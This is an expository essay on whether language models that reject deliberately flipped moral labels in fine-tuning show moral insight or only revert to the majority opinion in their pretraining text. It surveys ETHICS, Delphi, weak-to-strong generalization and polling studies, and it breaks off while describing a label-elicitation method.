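# Majority opinion as a rival explanation when language models resist mistaken moral labels

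## Mistaken moral labels and the test built on them

In a planted-error test, researchers train a language model on a collection of moral judgments, some of which they have deliberately made mistaken, and then check whether the model repeats the mistakes or rejects them. If the model gives the right verdict despite being trained on the wrong one, it may have some grasp of what makes that verdict right. But the model also learned from an enormous amount of human writing before the experiment began, so it may simply be going back to the majority view in that writing.

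### Pretraining, fine-tuning and labels

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the web. Nobody tells it which acts are right, but people often praise and blame each other in writing, and a model that predicts such writing well has to pick up some of the pattern in what they praise and blame. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

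Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of labelled examples. In an invented example, "I read my partner's private messages while she was asleep", the moral label, or the verdict attached to the act, might be "wrong". The model assigns one probability to "wrong" and another to "not wrong", and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the attached label more probable. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several existing pretrained models this way on a dataset called ETHICS, whose commonsense items have only these two labels.

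In the usual set-up, training tries to reduce the penalty $-\log P(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the case and $y$ its label. This penalty doesn't depend on whether the label is right. Suppose a model already gives "wrong" a probability of 0.95 for the message case. If the label is "wrong", the penalty is about 0.05 and training changes little. If someone has switched the label to "not wrong", the penalty is about 3.0. Training therefore pushes hardest towards a planted error where the model was most confident of the opposite label, which is part of why it is striking when a model keeps its original answer.

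### How the test runs

The researchers start with a moral dataset whose labels they treat as correct. They set part of it aside for testing and flip the labels on a known share of the rest, so that "wrong" becomes "not wrong" and the reverse. For example, flipping 20% of 10,000 training cases creates 2,000 errors. The researchers keep a list of the flipped cases. They fine-tune a base model on the whole training set, with nothing to mark the bad labels, then give it cases without labels and record its verdicts.

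Some of those cases should be ones whose labels were flipped in training, and some should be new. Suppose the message case was flipped. After fine-tuning, the researchers present it again, along with a case that was not in the training data: "I opened my housemate's letters from the bank to see how much he earns." A model can memorise one flipped label without changing its verdicts on anything else, so its scores on the flipped and new cases can differ.

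If the model returns the original verdict on 1,500 of the 2,000 flipped cases, it has resisted 75% of the planted errors and reproduced 25%. New cases have no planted labels, so the model is scored on how often it agrees with the untouched labels. That score needs a comparison, because models also make ordinary mistakes. The obvious comparison is a second copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on the same cases with no labels flipped.

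Deliberately flipping labels is a common technique outside ethics. *GreenRFM* (2026), a paper on models that interpret medical scans, flipped confirmed positive and negative findings at six rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. It trained a model at each rate and scored it on unseen cases with unflipped labels. Varying the rate is useful because when a random half of all binary labels are flipped, the labels carry no information about the original verdicts, so a model that still gives those verdicts must be getting them from somewhere else.

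The researchers also have to decide which cases to mislabel. If they choose them at random, most other cases about privacy keep their correct labels. If they instead mark every case of reading someone's messages "not wrong", the errors form a consistent rule that a model could learn and apply to the housemate's letters.

No published experiment seems to have run this whole procedure on moral labels. The closest is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They fine-tuned base models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by smaller, weaker models, using 22 language datasets that included ethics. The errors came from the weak models' own limitations, so they clustered on particular kinds of case, and Burns and colleagues consider such errors much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Two features of their design apply directly here. They trained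 a comparison model on the true labels, and they measured what is effectively a reproduction rate, the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the strong model agreed with.

### Reproduction and resistance

In reproduction, or label imitation, the model answers "not wrong" for the message case because training rewarded that answer, and it may give the same answer for the bank letters. Burns and colleagues remark that one would naively expect this kind of training to make a model copy its supervisor, errors included. They hoped otherwise because a strong pretrained model may already represent the task well. In that case, the labels only have to indicate which task is meant, and even fairly poor labels might do that.

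An early hint that models might resist mistaken labels came from prompting, which puts examples in the model's input without training it on them. In *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short items from the ETHICS dataset, along with examples whose labels were random. It still matched the dataset's verdicts 80.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the largest original GPT-3 model with ordinary examples. A few bad examples in a prompt influence a model much less than thousands in fine-tuning, so this is weak evidence about the planted-error test itself, but it suggests that resistance could happen.

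People would like models to resist mistaken moral labels because moral questions, unlike chess moves or proofs, have no answer key. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog argues that the largest obstacle to getting good philosophical work out of AI is that answers in philosophy are generally unverifiable. One of several ways around this that the essay discusses, credited to Carl Shulman, is to build AIs that reason in different ways, find out which do best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust those on the questions without. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the reasoning that works in checkable fields may be the wrong kind for ethics, where a system with bad starting intuitions could become perfectly consistent and still be mistaken.

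A planted-error test seems to avoid that gap because it examines moral verdicts themselves. The researchers know which labels they changed, so they can use the original labels as an answer key, though any mistakes in those labels would carry over into the key.

### Where the "correct" labels come from

Those labels come from crowds, which are an awkward source but probably the only one available at this scale. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) attributes the shortage of good moral labels to disagreement among annotators and to norms that differ between societies and change over time. The two datasets that matter most here, ETHICS and the Commonsense Norm Bank, handle disagreement differently.

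ETHICS has over 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases rather than dilemmas. For the short commonsense items, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote pairs of similarly worded scenarios in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in one but not the other. The message case might be paired with "I read my partner's shopping list while she was asleep." Other workers then relabelled the items, and the researchers discarded any with too little agreement. The longer commonsense cases came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

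The last column below follows from the thresholds. It gives the most support the opposite label could have had among the people who judged a retained item.

| Part of ETHICS | Judges per item | Condition for keeping it | Most support for the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice, duties, short commonsense | 5 workers | At least 4 agree | 1 in 5 |
| Virtues | 3 workers | All agree | None |
| Well-being | 7 workers | A majority agrees | 3 in 7 |
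| Long commonsense | Reddit voters, at least 100 votes | At least 95% give one verdict | 1 in 20 |

Besides applying the thresholds, Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed Reddit posts that were highly political or sexual. They did collect about a thousand Reddit cases on which voters split nearly evenly, to see whether models could detect controversy, but those cases have no correct verdict in ETHICS. The researchers also framed the question in terms of majority opinion when they tried GPT-3 on the justice and duty items, asking, "Would most people believe this reasonable or unreasonable to say?"

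Five raters are a small sample, so passing the threshold doesn't guarantee wide agreement. If the wider population were evenly split on some act, at least four of five randomly chosen raters would still agree 37.5% of the time. The researchers worked hard to avoid such items, so few can have got in, and later checks suggest that the labels do reflect wide agreement. Albrecht and colleagues recruited new workers, whose answers matched the commonsense labels 93.7% of the time. The largest share of the mismatches, 44.2%, came from workers who had assumed something different about the situation, and another 10.9% were misclicks. For example, a worker who marks the message case "not wrong" may be imagining a couple who share everything, rather than approving of snooping. So a flipped label probably has even less real moral support than the vote counts suggest.

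The ETHICS workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Little else is known about them because the annotation came with no demographic information, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). Hendrycks and colleagues had workers in India relabel the short commonsense test items, with ten workers per item, and the majority label matched the original 93.9% of the time. They suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. The consensus on the uncontroversial cases in ETHICS evidently extends somewhat beyond the original workers.

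The Norm Bank is much bigger and much less filtered than ETHICS. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, assembled it to train Delphi, a system that predicts people's moral judgments of everyday situations. It holds about 1.7 million judgments taken from existing datasets and converted to a common format. About 1.5 million come from a single collection of everyday social norms, and only 21,000 from ETHICS. No single agreement threshold applies to the whole Norm Bank, so a given label may record one worker's opinion, whereas an ETHICS label records a counted majority. According to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the Reddit forum also supplies all or much of three of the datasets in the original version. Its threads are public web pages, so the cases and the crowd's verdicts on them could well have been in a base model's pretraining data.

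In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) say that the Norm Bank describes what its participants thought, which they do not necessarily endorse. The participants were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The project's 2021 paper reported that Delphi predicted "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time, while the 2025 article more precisely describes the same figure as the rate at which Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels. Between the two publications, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics objected that Delphi's makers had presented it as a future source of moral judgment, when its training data only recorded what some people happened to think.

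A planted-error test on either dataset is open to the same objection. When researchers flip a label to create an error, they replace a verdict that most raters gave with one that few or none gave, which may not be an error. This hardly matters in the message case, because the popular verdict is very likely right. But raters from a society in which husbands routinely opened their wives' letters, and people saw nothing wrong with it, would label that act "not wrong". The planted "error" would then be "wrong", and a model that resisted it would score well by keeping a mistaken label.

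Burns and colleagues list a related worry, which they call pretraining leakage, among the limits of their experiments. Their base models had already learned from text in which people perform the tasks competently, which may have made good answers unusually easy to bring out despite poor labels. For moral labels, the leakage would consist of opinions in the pretraining text.

Under the rival explanation, a model that rejects planted errors is returning to the majority opinion in its pretraining text. On a dataset whose correct labels are themselves majority verdicts, doing so would produce the same score as good moral judgment.

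## Why resisting planted errors does not show moral insight

The argument from resistance to moral insight has three premises:

1. Researchers trained the model on mistaken moral labels.
2. The model rejected those labels.
3. The best explanation for the rejection is that the model tracks moral truth.

Anyone with the list of flipped cases can check premise 2. Premise 1 depends on the majority having been right about those cases, which is easy to grant for the message case. Premise 3 is a comparison, so it needs a list of rival explanations.

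Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence in an interview with the university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026). Performance is producing appropriate verdicts, and competence is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Resisting planted errors is performance, and premise 3 infers competence from it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits Haas and colleagues with describing a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. A model could pass a planted-error test in this way, by imitating its pretraining text instead of the wrong labels it has just learned from.

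### Four explanations

Under label imitation, the model simply reproduces its fine-tuning labels, errors included.

In within-set correction, the model rejects a planted error because similar cases with correct labels outweigh it in the same training set. Suppose the set contains fifty cases of snooping, ten of them with flipped labels. The rule that snooping is wrong fits the other forty, and a model that learns this rule will apply it to all fifty. The model needs pretraining in order to represent the cases as similar, but it needn't have learned any opinion about snooping from it. If forty of the cases had been labelled "not wrong", the model would have learned the opposite rule.

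In prior-reversion, the model rejects a label because it conflicts with the pretraining consensus, the moral verdict that prevails in the model's pretraining text. For example, most people who write about reading a partner's messages condemn it, and the model returns to their verdict when a label contradicts it.

A model tracks the truth when it reaches a verdict because of what makes that verdict correct, so it would reach the same verdict even if most people disagreed. For example, if reading a partner's messages is wrong because she never agreed to it, a truth-tracking model judges it wrong because she never agreed.

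Prior-reversion and truth-tracking differ on whether a model's verdict would change if the consensus in its pretraining data did. If a model were pretrained on the writings of a society that accepts husbands opening their wives' letters, it would call the practice "not wrong" under prior-reversion but "wrong" under truth-tracking, since the wives there haven't agreed to it either. Both explanations draw on pretraining. Tracing the resistance to pretraining would therefore not count against truth-tracking, because a language model has to learn about trust and consent from somewhere.

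When researchers flip labels at random in a dataset like ETHICS, the flipped label on the message case contradicts the truth, the majority view and most of the labels on similar cases. Within-set correction, prior-reversion and truth-tracking therefore all predict that the model will reject the flipped label, and only label imitation predicts that it will accept it.

### What a rejection is worth

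This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much we can learn from the result. Nobody has measured the real ones. Each of the four explanations starts with a probability of 0.25. The model would reject a planted error with probability 0.1 under label imitation and 0.8 under each of the other three. After a rejection, the updated probability of each explanation is its starting probability times its chance of rejection, divided by the sum of all four products, which is 0.025 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.625.

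| Explanation | Start | Chance of rejection | After one rejection | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label imitation | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Within-set correction | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.332 |
| Prior-reversion | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.332 |
| Truth-tracking | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.332 |

So a rejection does count for something. It raises truth-tracking from 0.25 to 0.32, but only because label imitation has lost ground. More cases of the same kind can't take truth-tracking past one third. Writing $T$ for truth-tracking, $C$ for prior-reversion and $R$ for a rejection,

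$$\frac{P(T \mid R)}{P(C \mid R)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(C)} \times \frac{0.8}{0.8},$$

and the last factor is 1 however often the researchers repeat the test.

The starting odds therefore determine which explanation is more probable, and equal odds may be generous to truth-tracking. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their moral mistakes, so it favours popular opinion wherever that differs from a sound principle. A defender of truth-tracking could answer that a model might learn a few general principles because they are a compact way to predict millions of verdicts. But if someone starts with probabilities of 0.4 for prior-reversion and 0.1 for truth-tracking, one rejection raises them to about 0.51 and 0.13, which leaves the odds at four to one.

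A defender could also dispute that both explanations give a 0.8 chance of rejection. If truth-tracking gave a 0.9 chance and prior-reversion only 0.8, forty independent rejections in a row would favour truth-tracking by more than 100 to 1. But nobody has a principled way to predict such a difference in advance, and prior-reversion could just as well give the higher chance, since a model might hold a popular opinion very confidently.

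Within-set correction is easier to test. The researchers can flip the label on every snooping case, so that no correctly labelled neighbours remain. Suppose this lowers the chance of rejection under within-set correction to 0.1 and leaves the other figures unchanged. If the four explanations again start out equally likely, then after a rejection label imitation and within-set correction each have a probability of about 0.06, and prior-reversion and truth-tracking each have about 0.44. To tell those last two apart, the researchers need cases where the truth and the majority disagree, such as planted errors that most people share.

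### Pretraining leakage

The same worry came up earlier for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model does better than the weaker supervisor whose flawed labels it was trained on. Burns and colleagues list this leakage as a limitation of their experiments. They suggest that it could have happened indirectly, through questions on online forums or slightly different versions of the same task. For example, they think it highly likely that the pretraining data included questions similar to those in SciQ, a set of simple science questions. Future systems may have abilities that do not appear in any human text, and those could be harder to bring out, so results from today's models might be too optimistic.

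Burns and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If they are right, leakage is a particular problem for the early evidence from GPT-3, which mostly kept to the ETHICS verdicts even when its prompt contained random labels.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes one check with images that avoids leaked answers. AlexNet, an older image classifier, supplied flawed labels to models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from pictures without any labels. The DINO models still did significantly better than AlexNet, so a model can outdo its supervisor without having seen the answers beforehand. It's hard to think of a moral version of this check, because ordinary descriptions of what people do are full of words like "snooped" that already express a moral verdict.

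Leakage also causes a different problem in ethics. People who write about simple science mostly get it right, so the answers that leak in the SciQ case are mostly correct, though experimenters may overestimate how easily they can get them from a model. The moral opinions that leak may be wrong. A model that reverts to them will reject bad labels where the popular view is right and good labels where it is wrong. The moral counterpart of an ability that no text displays would be a correct verdict that conflicts with the consensus in the pretraining data. Someone hoping for moral insight from AI would presumably want such verdicts most.

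EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with openly available models, describes the effect in terms of priors. The training labels are better evidence for the weak supervisor's rough rules than for the truth, but the strong model starts with a higher prior on the truth. On a moral dataset whose answer key records majority verdicts, a high prior on the truth would look exactly like a high prior on what most people say. EleutherAI adds that even when a model happens to generalize as desired, someone must verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Ethics has no agreed signal of that kind. The replication provides little evidence about moral labels, because on three of the ETHICS datasets even the small supervisor was almost perfect, leaving the strong model hardly any errors to resist.

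Writing new test questions prevents a model from reciting a remembered answer, but it doesn't remove leaked opinion, because popular principles extend to new cases. For example, a model that has absorbed only the popular view of snooping will probably still answer "wrong" when asked about a device that records a sleeping partner's dreams. According to UAB Reporter, May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and elsewhere recommend new questions in a *Nature* paper because models already know the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

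Some recent evidence suggests that a model's most prominent distinction can displace the one researchers want. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied ways to get accurate answers from a model without reliable labels for the task. They argue that the usual test datasets make these methods look better than they are, often because nothing in the data is more salient to the model than truth. So they used political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. Most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might outweigh truth, though they did not test moral consensus against moral truth. The methods' failures were visible because the two labels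 were uncorrelated. In ETHICS, the popular verdict and the "correct" verdict coincide, so a method that picked up popular opinion instead of moral truth would still score well.

### The reply from reasons

A defender of premise 3 might suggest asking the model to explain its answer. If it rejects the planted label and explains that the partner never agreed to have her messages read, it seems to have understood the case. Models are good at producing such explanations. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models wrote rubrics for moral analyses, listing the considerations that matter in each case. Their rubrics captured 83–89% of the considerations in human-written ones.

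The consensus explanation also predicts a large overlap between the model's reasons and human-written considerations. People on forums who condemn snooping usually say why, so a model can absorb the popular reasons from its pretraining text along with the popular verdicts.

The reasons models give would be better evidence if they produced the verdicts, but there are grounds to doubt that they do. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas. Another model sorted the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment up to universal principles. It placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. Stated reasons and chosen actions were fairly well associated overall, at 0.61 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association. But some models gave high-minded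 justifications for choices more typical of lower stages.

Kasat and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it. They call this "moral ventriloquism". The uniformly high stages are weak evidence for it, because a committed Kantian would also appeal to universal principles in every dilemma. The mismatches between reasons and choices are better evidence, at least for the models that show them.

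Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared reasons more directly. Human annotators and models judged 500 items from ETHICS, and for some kinds of item they also picked the moral principles behind their verdicts. On the commonsense items, the principles chosen by different frontier models overlapped by 0.687 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those chosen by models and humans overlapped by 0.350. Humans overlapped with each other by only 0.420, so the low overlap between models and humans may not reflect a big difference in moral outlook. Machidon and colleagues don't treat these stated reasons as evidence of what caused a model's output.

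A better test is to change the facts and see whether the verdict changes. May points out that lying to a spouse is usually acceptable when it's part of a surprise party, but no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. If a model's verdict changes for the party but not for the weekday, it depends on something relevant, which is more than the model's explanations could establish. But most people judge these cases the same way, so a model that had learned the consensus in enough detail would too.

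### The reply from convergence

Suppose that models from several rival companies all reject the same planted error. The companies trained their models separately but on much of the same public text, so the models' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their conclusions independently. If that text condemns snooping, prior-reversion and truth-tracking both predict that the models will agree.

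Machidon and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88–89% of items and matched each other on 91.2%. Since each item had two possible labels, these figures imply that a typical pair of models both disagreed with the human majority on about 7% of items. If their disagreements with the majority were unrelated, that share would be about 1.3%.

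The models may have been right in those cases and the humans wrong. But each human majority came from only three annotators, who could easily have differed from the prevailing view in the models' training text. Some shared feature of the companies' later training might also explain the disagreement.

On questions with known answers, language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Errors were more alike among the more accurate models, even when these had different developers and designs. So agreement among the best models, which a defender of moral insight would most like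 to cite, is far from independent confirmation. Agreement would be stronger evidence of moral insight if the models had been pretrained on text from societies with opposed moral views.

### The reply from scale

In the weak-to-strong experiments, larger models agreed less often with their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, because the larger models had been trained to fit the mistaken labels and had more capacity to do so. If resistance grows with general ability, it may reflect better judgment.

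A larger model is better at predicting text, so it should also predict more accurately what most people think. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and compared their choices with preferences drawn from 40 million human decisions. Larger models came closer to the human average, with a tenfold increase in size reducing the distance by about 21%, and they also varied less. Takemoto suggests that they may be converging on a set of preferences that reflects their training data, or may only be becoming more consistent. Neither explanation requires moral insight, and the human average in these dilemmas measures only what people prefer.

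Larger models can also resist "errors" when resisting is plainly a failure. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models did worse, includes one where the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including, in one case, the misspelling "prios". Small models typically succeeded, but larger ones failed more often, perhaps because they predicted normal sentences more strongly. Some model families showed signs of improving again at the largest sizes. *Inverse Scaling* warns of problems where conventional wisdom is incorrect and a model can't set it aside.

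Larger models also don't always resist more. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models on prompts containing examples with flipped labels. Small models mostly kept to their original answers, while large ones followed the flipped labels, the reverse of the pattern in the weak-to-strong experiments. The results may differ because one used prompting and the other fine-tuning. Either way, a defender of the moral-insight explanation can't assume that more capable models reliably resist more.

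*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more capable models from the major providers were further from the average answers of a representative sample of US adults. They tended to give more weight than the public to the values that liberals emphasise, and less to those that conservatives emphasise. This is evidence against the idea that larger models simply move towards public opinion, but it need not count against the consensus explanation. Prior-reversion is a return to the majority in the pretraining text, and the people who write most of that text aren't a representative sample of US adults. The models had also been trained further as assistants, and the differences clustered by company, which fits the idea that this later training caused them.

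## The moral consensus a model absorbs from its training text

The pretraining consensus, the verdict that prevails in a model's pretraining text, can differ from public opinion. People who see nothing wrong with eating meat rarely write essays about it, while people who object often do, so the text could lean against eating meat even though most people do it. The consensus can also differ from expert opinion, because moral philosophers write only a tiny share of the web. It also differs from the values a developer adds after pretraining. A company may train its assistant to present both sides when a user asks about eating meat, but that doesn't change the text its base model learned from.

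A consensus can be strong or weak. Perhaps 95% of the people who write about reading a partner's messages condemn it, while those who write about eating meat split 55 to 45. The consensus also depends on context, because a base model predicts how a particular text will continue. It will probably continue "Eating meat is" differently on a vegan forum than in a barbecue cookbook. For a planted-error test, the relevant verdict is what the base model would give on the test's own cases and in the same format.

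### Whose opinions the text contains

Pretraining gives someone who posts every day far more influence than someone who never writes online, whereas a survey counts each respondent once, perhaps with some weighting. Most of the text comes from the web, so recent decades far outweigh earlier ones, and English outweighs every other language. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, note that English-centric training text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

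Researchers have looked for this skew by giving models opinion polls. In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer and compared it with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with $N$ ordered answers, the score is

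$$1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{group}})}{N-1},$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps by which one would have to move the model's answers to match the group's. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" and the model always picks the next of four options, the score is 0.67. If it always picks the last option, the score is 0.

Santurkar and colleagues found that, on most topics, the models they tested matched the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The base model davinci was about equally close to very conservative respondents (0.772) and very liberal ones (0.768). But text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, was closer to very liberal respondents (0.711) than to very conservative ones (0.661). Feedback training also moved models towards the views of educated and wealthy people. A chat assistant's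 liberal lean is therefore poor evidence about its pretraining text. However, every model, including the base models, represented Mormons, widowed people and the over-65s poorly.

More recent work supports the distinction between base models and assistants. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about economic matters. Each model answered many times in its own words, as if it were a member of the public, and another model sorted the answers into the poll's categories. To match the poll, about 26% of the answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B would have had to change, compared with 46% for the post-trained version. An even split among the four options would have required changing 27%, so the base model wasn't very accurate either, although its errors tended to fall on neighbouring options.

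When the researchers instead asked the models to estimate how the public would divide, the post-trained versions usually did better. An assistant can evidently predict what most people think and still answer differently. Grief-Albert and colleagues add that their poll dates from 2019, while the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, and that nobody knows whether such models reflect the opinions of one period or a blend of several.

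*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) gives some evidence of how closely models match opinion in different countries and periods. It uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about politics, religion and ethics. On the same 0-to-1 scale, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 for the United States and Chile and about 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar, and it was not especially close to China. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were both closest to the latest of three successive waves of the survey.

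The amount of text from a country can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 also came surprisingly close to opinion in Slovakia and Mongolia. When Liu and colleagues asked questions in Chinese instead of English, DeepSeek-R1's score for China rose from 0.817 to 0.850, which suggests that a model may absorb a somewhat different consensus from each language. But all of these models were further trained as assistants, and Liu and colleagues think recent human feedback may be one reason they match recent opinion.

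### Three ways to measure the consensus

The easiest way to estimate the pretraining consensus is from an opinion survey. Surveys have known samples and careful wording, but they measure people's opinions rather than text. Using one as a stand-in assumes that the people who write about an act agree with the public, which is doubtful in the case of eating meat. Surveys also cover few acts. The World Values Survey has 19 questions on whether practices such as divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes are justifiable, and none on reading a partner's messages.

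Researchers could instead search the pretraining text for passages about an act and count the verdicts. This is the most direct method, but it can count sarcasm, quotations or a villain's dialogue as sincere opinion. It also misses verdicts that are too obvious to state. Hardly anyone writes that it's wrong to push strangers down the stairs, yet a model can learn the prevailing view from how people write about injuries and bullies. Many developers also don't release their pretraining text, which is why Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, could not check whether their test questions had leaked into the pretraining of Meta's Llama models. The Allen Institute for AI does publish the text it trains its OLMo models on.

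The remaining method is to give the base model a case and compare the probabilities it assigns to "wrong" and "not wrong" as continuations. This draws on everything the model has learned, including what no passage states outright, but the result depends heavily on wording. Models can favour an answer because of its position in a list, and they favour common words over rare ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) at Utrecht University gave small models pairs of sentences such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". They took the difference in log probability as a moral score and averaged it over five pairs of moral terms. People in the World Values Survey rated the 19 practices at −0.576 on average, on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1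 (always justifiable). The models' averages were all positive, from 0.10 to 0.47. The training text is unlikely to be favorable to bribery and tax fraud on balance. A simpler explanation is that words like "right" and "good" are common, which raises the probability of sentences containing them.

In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) applied much the same method to more models and correlated the scores with the survey. The correlation was 0.44 for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), 0.21 for the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million, and −0.33 for Llama 2 with 70 billion. The measure probably picks up a lot besides the moral views in the text, since GPT-2 scored so much higher than the far larger Llama 2.

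One possible correction is to subtract the lean that the model shows before it has seen any case. With $x$ as the case and $x_0$ as a neutral filler such as "I did something",

$$\text{lean}(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)}{P(\text{not wrong}\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid x_0)}{P(\text{not wrong}\mid x_0)}.$$

Averaging this over several wordings would help further.

Even after corrections of this kind, a base model's probabilities show which verdict it is more likely to give, but not whether prior-reversion or truth-tracking explains why. If a base model had somehow inferred an unpopular truth from its training text, its probabilities would be higher for that truth, and a researcher who treated them as a record of the consensus would wrongly conclude that the truth was popular. Researchers therefore need to check the probabilities against counts or surveys.

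### Moral verdicts in base models

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that pretraining alone produces moral verdicts. The researchers studied BERT, an early Google model trained to fill in missing words, which represents each sentence as a point in a space with many dimensions. They gave it questions such as "Should I lie?" and "Should I help?", and found the direction along which the points varied most. Acceptable acts lay towards one end and unacceptable acts towards the other. The researchers called this axis the "moral direction", and the position of any new phrase along it gives a moral score.

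These scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 online participants. They also picked out the more acceptable sentence in 84% of paired examples from ETHICS, without any training on that dataset. A few individual scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, give a better idea of what the method captures:

| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online participants |
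|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

BERT's scores separate killing time from killing people, which scored −1.0, so they reflect more than the verb. The score for eating meat might reflect a difference between text and public opinion. It might also be an error, like the score for helping old people, which is clearly too low. When Schramowski and colleagues found the direction from randomly chosen verbs, the correlation with human answers became moderate or disappeared, so the original correlation evidently depended partly on their selection of morally loaded verbs. They think BERT may mainly reflect English-speaking cultures of the 21st century, and they deny that such models show what is actually right or wrong.

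Yu and colleagues did something similar with seven newer base models and the same seven after further training. They looked for separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five categories of an influential theory in moral psychology. To find the direction for care, for example, they averaged a model's internal activity over scenarios about care and subtracted the average over the other scenarios. The directions also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same categories. The base models already had this structure, and further training changed only parts of it. Pushing a model's activity along one of the directions shifted its moral answers in predictable ways, so the model apparently uses them. However, a model could distinguish disloyalty from unfairness without condemning either, so these directions are only indirect evidence that it judges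 anything to be wrong.

### Drawing labels out of a base model

If base models carry moral verdicts, it should be possible to get a whole set of moral labels from one without giving it any. Wen and colleagues developed a general method for this, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for labels that fit together well according to the base model, and then fine-tunes the model on them. The score for a set of labels $D$ is

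$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ when its prompt contains all the other labelled cases. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked correct, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

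1. Give random labels to a few cases, typically eight.
2. Pick another case, and let the model choose the likeliest label for it in light of the labels so far.
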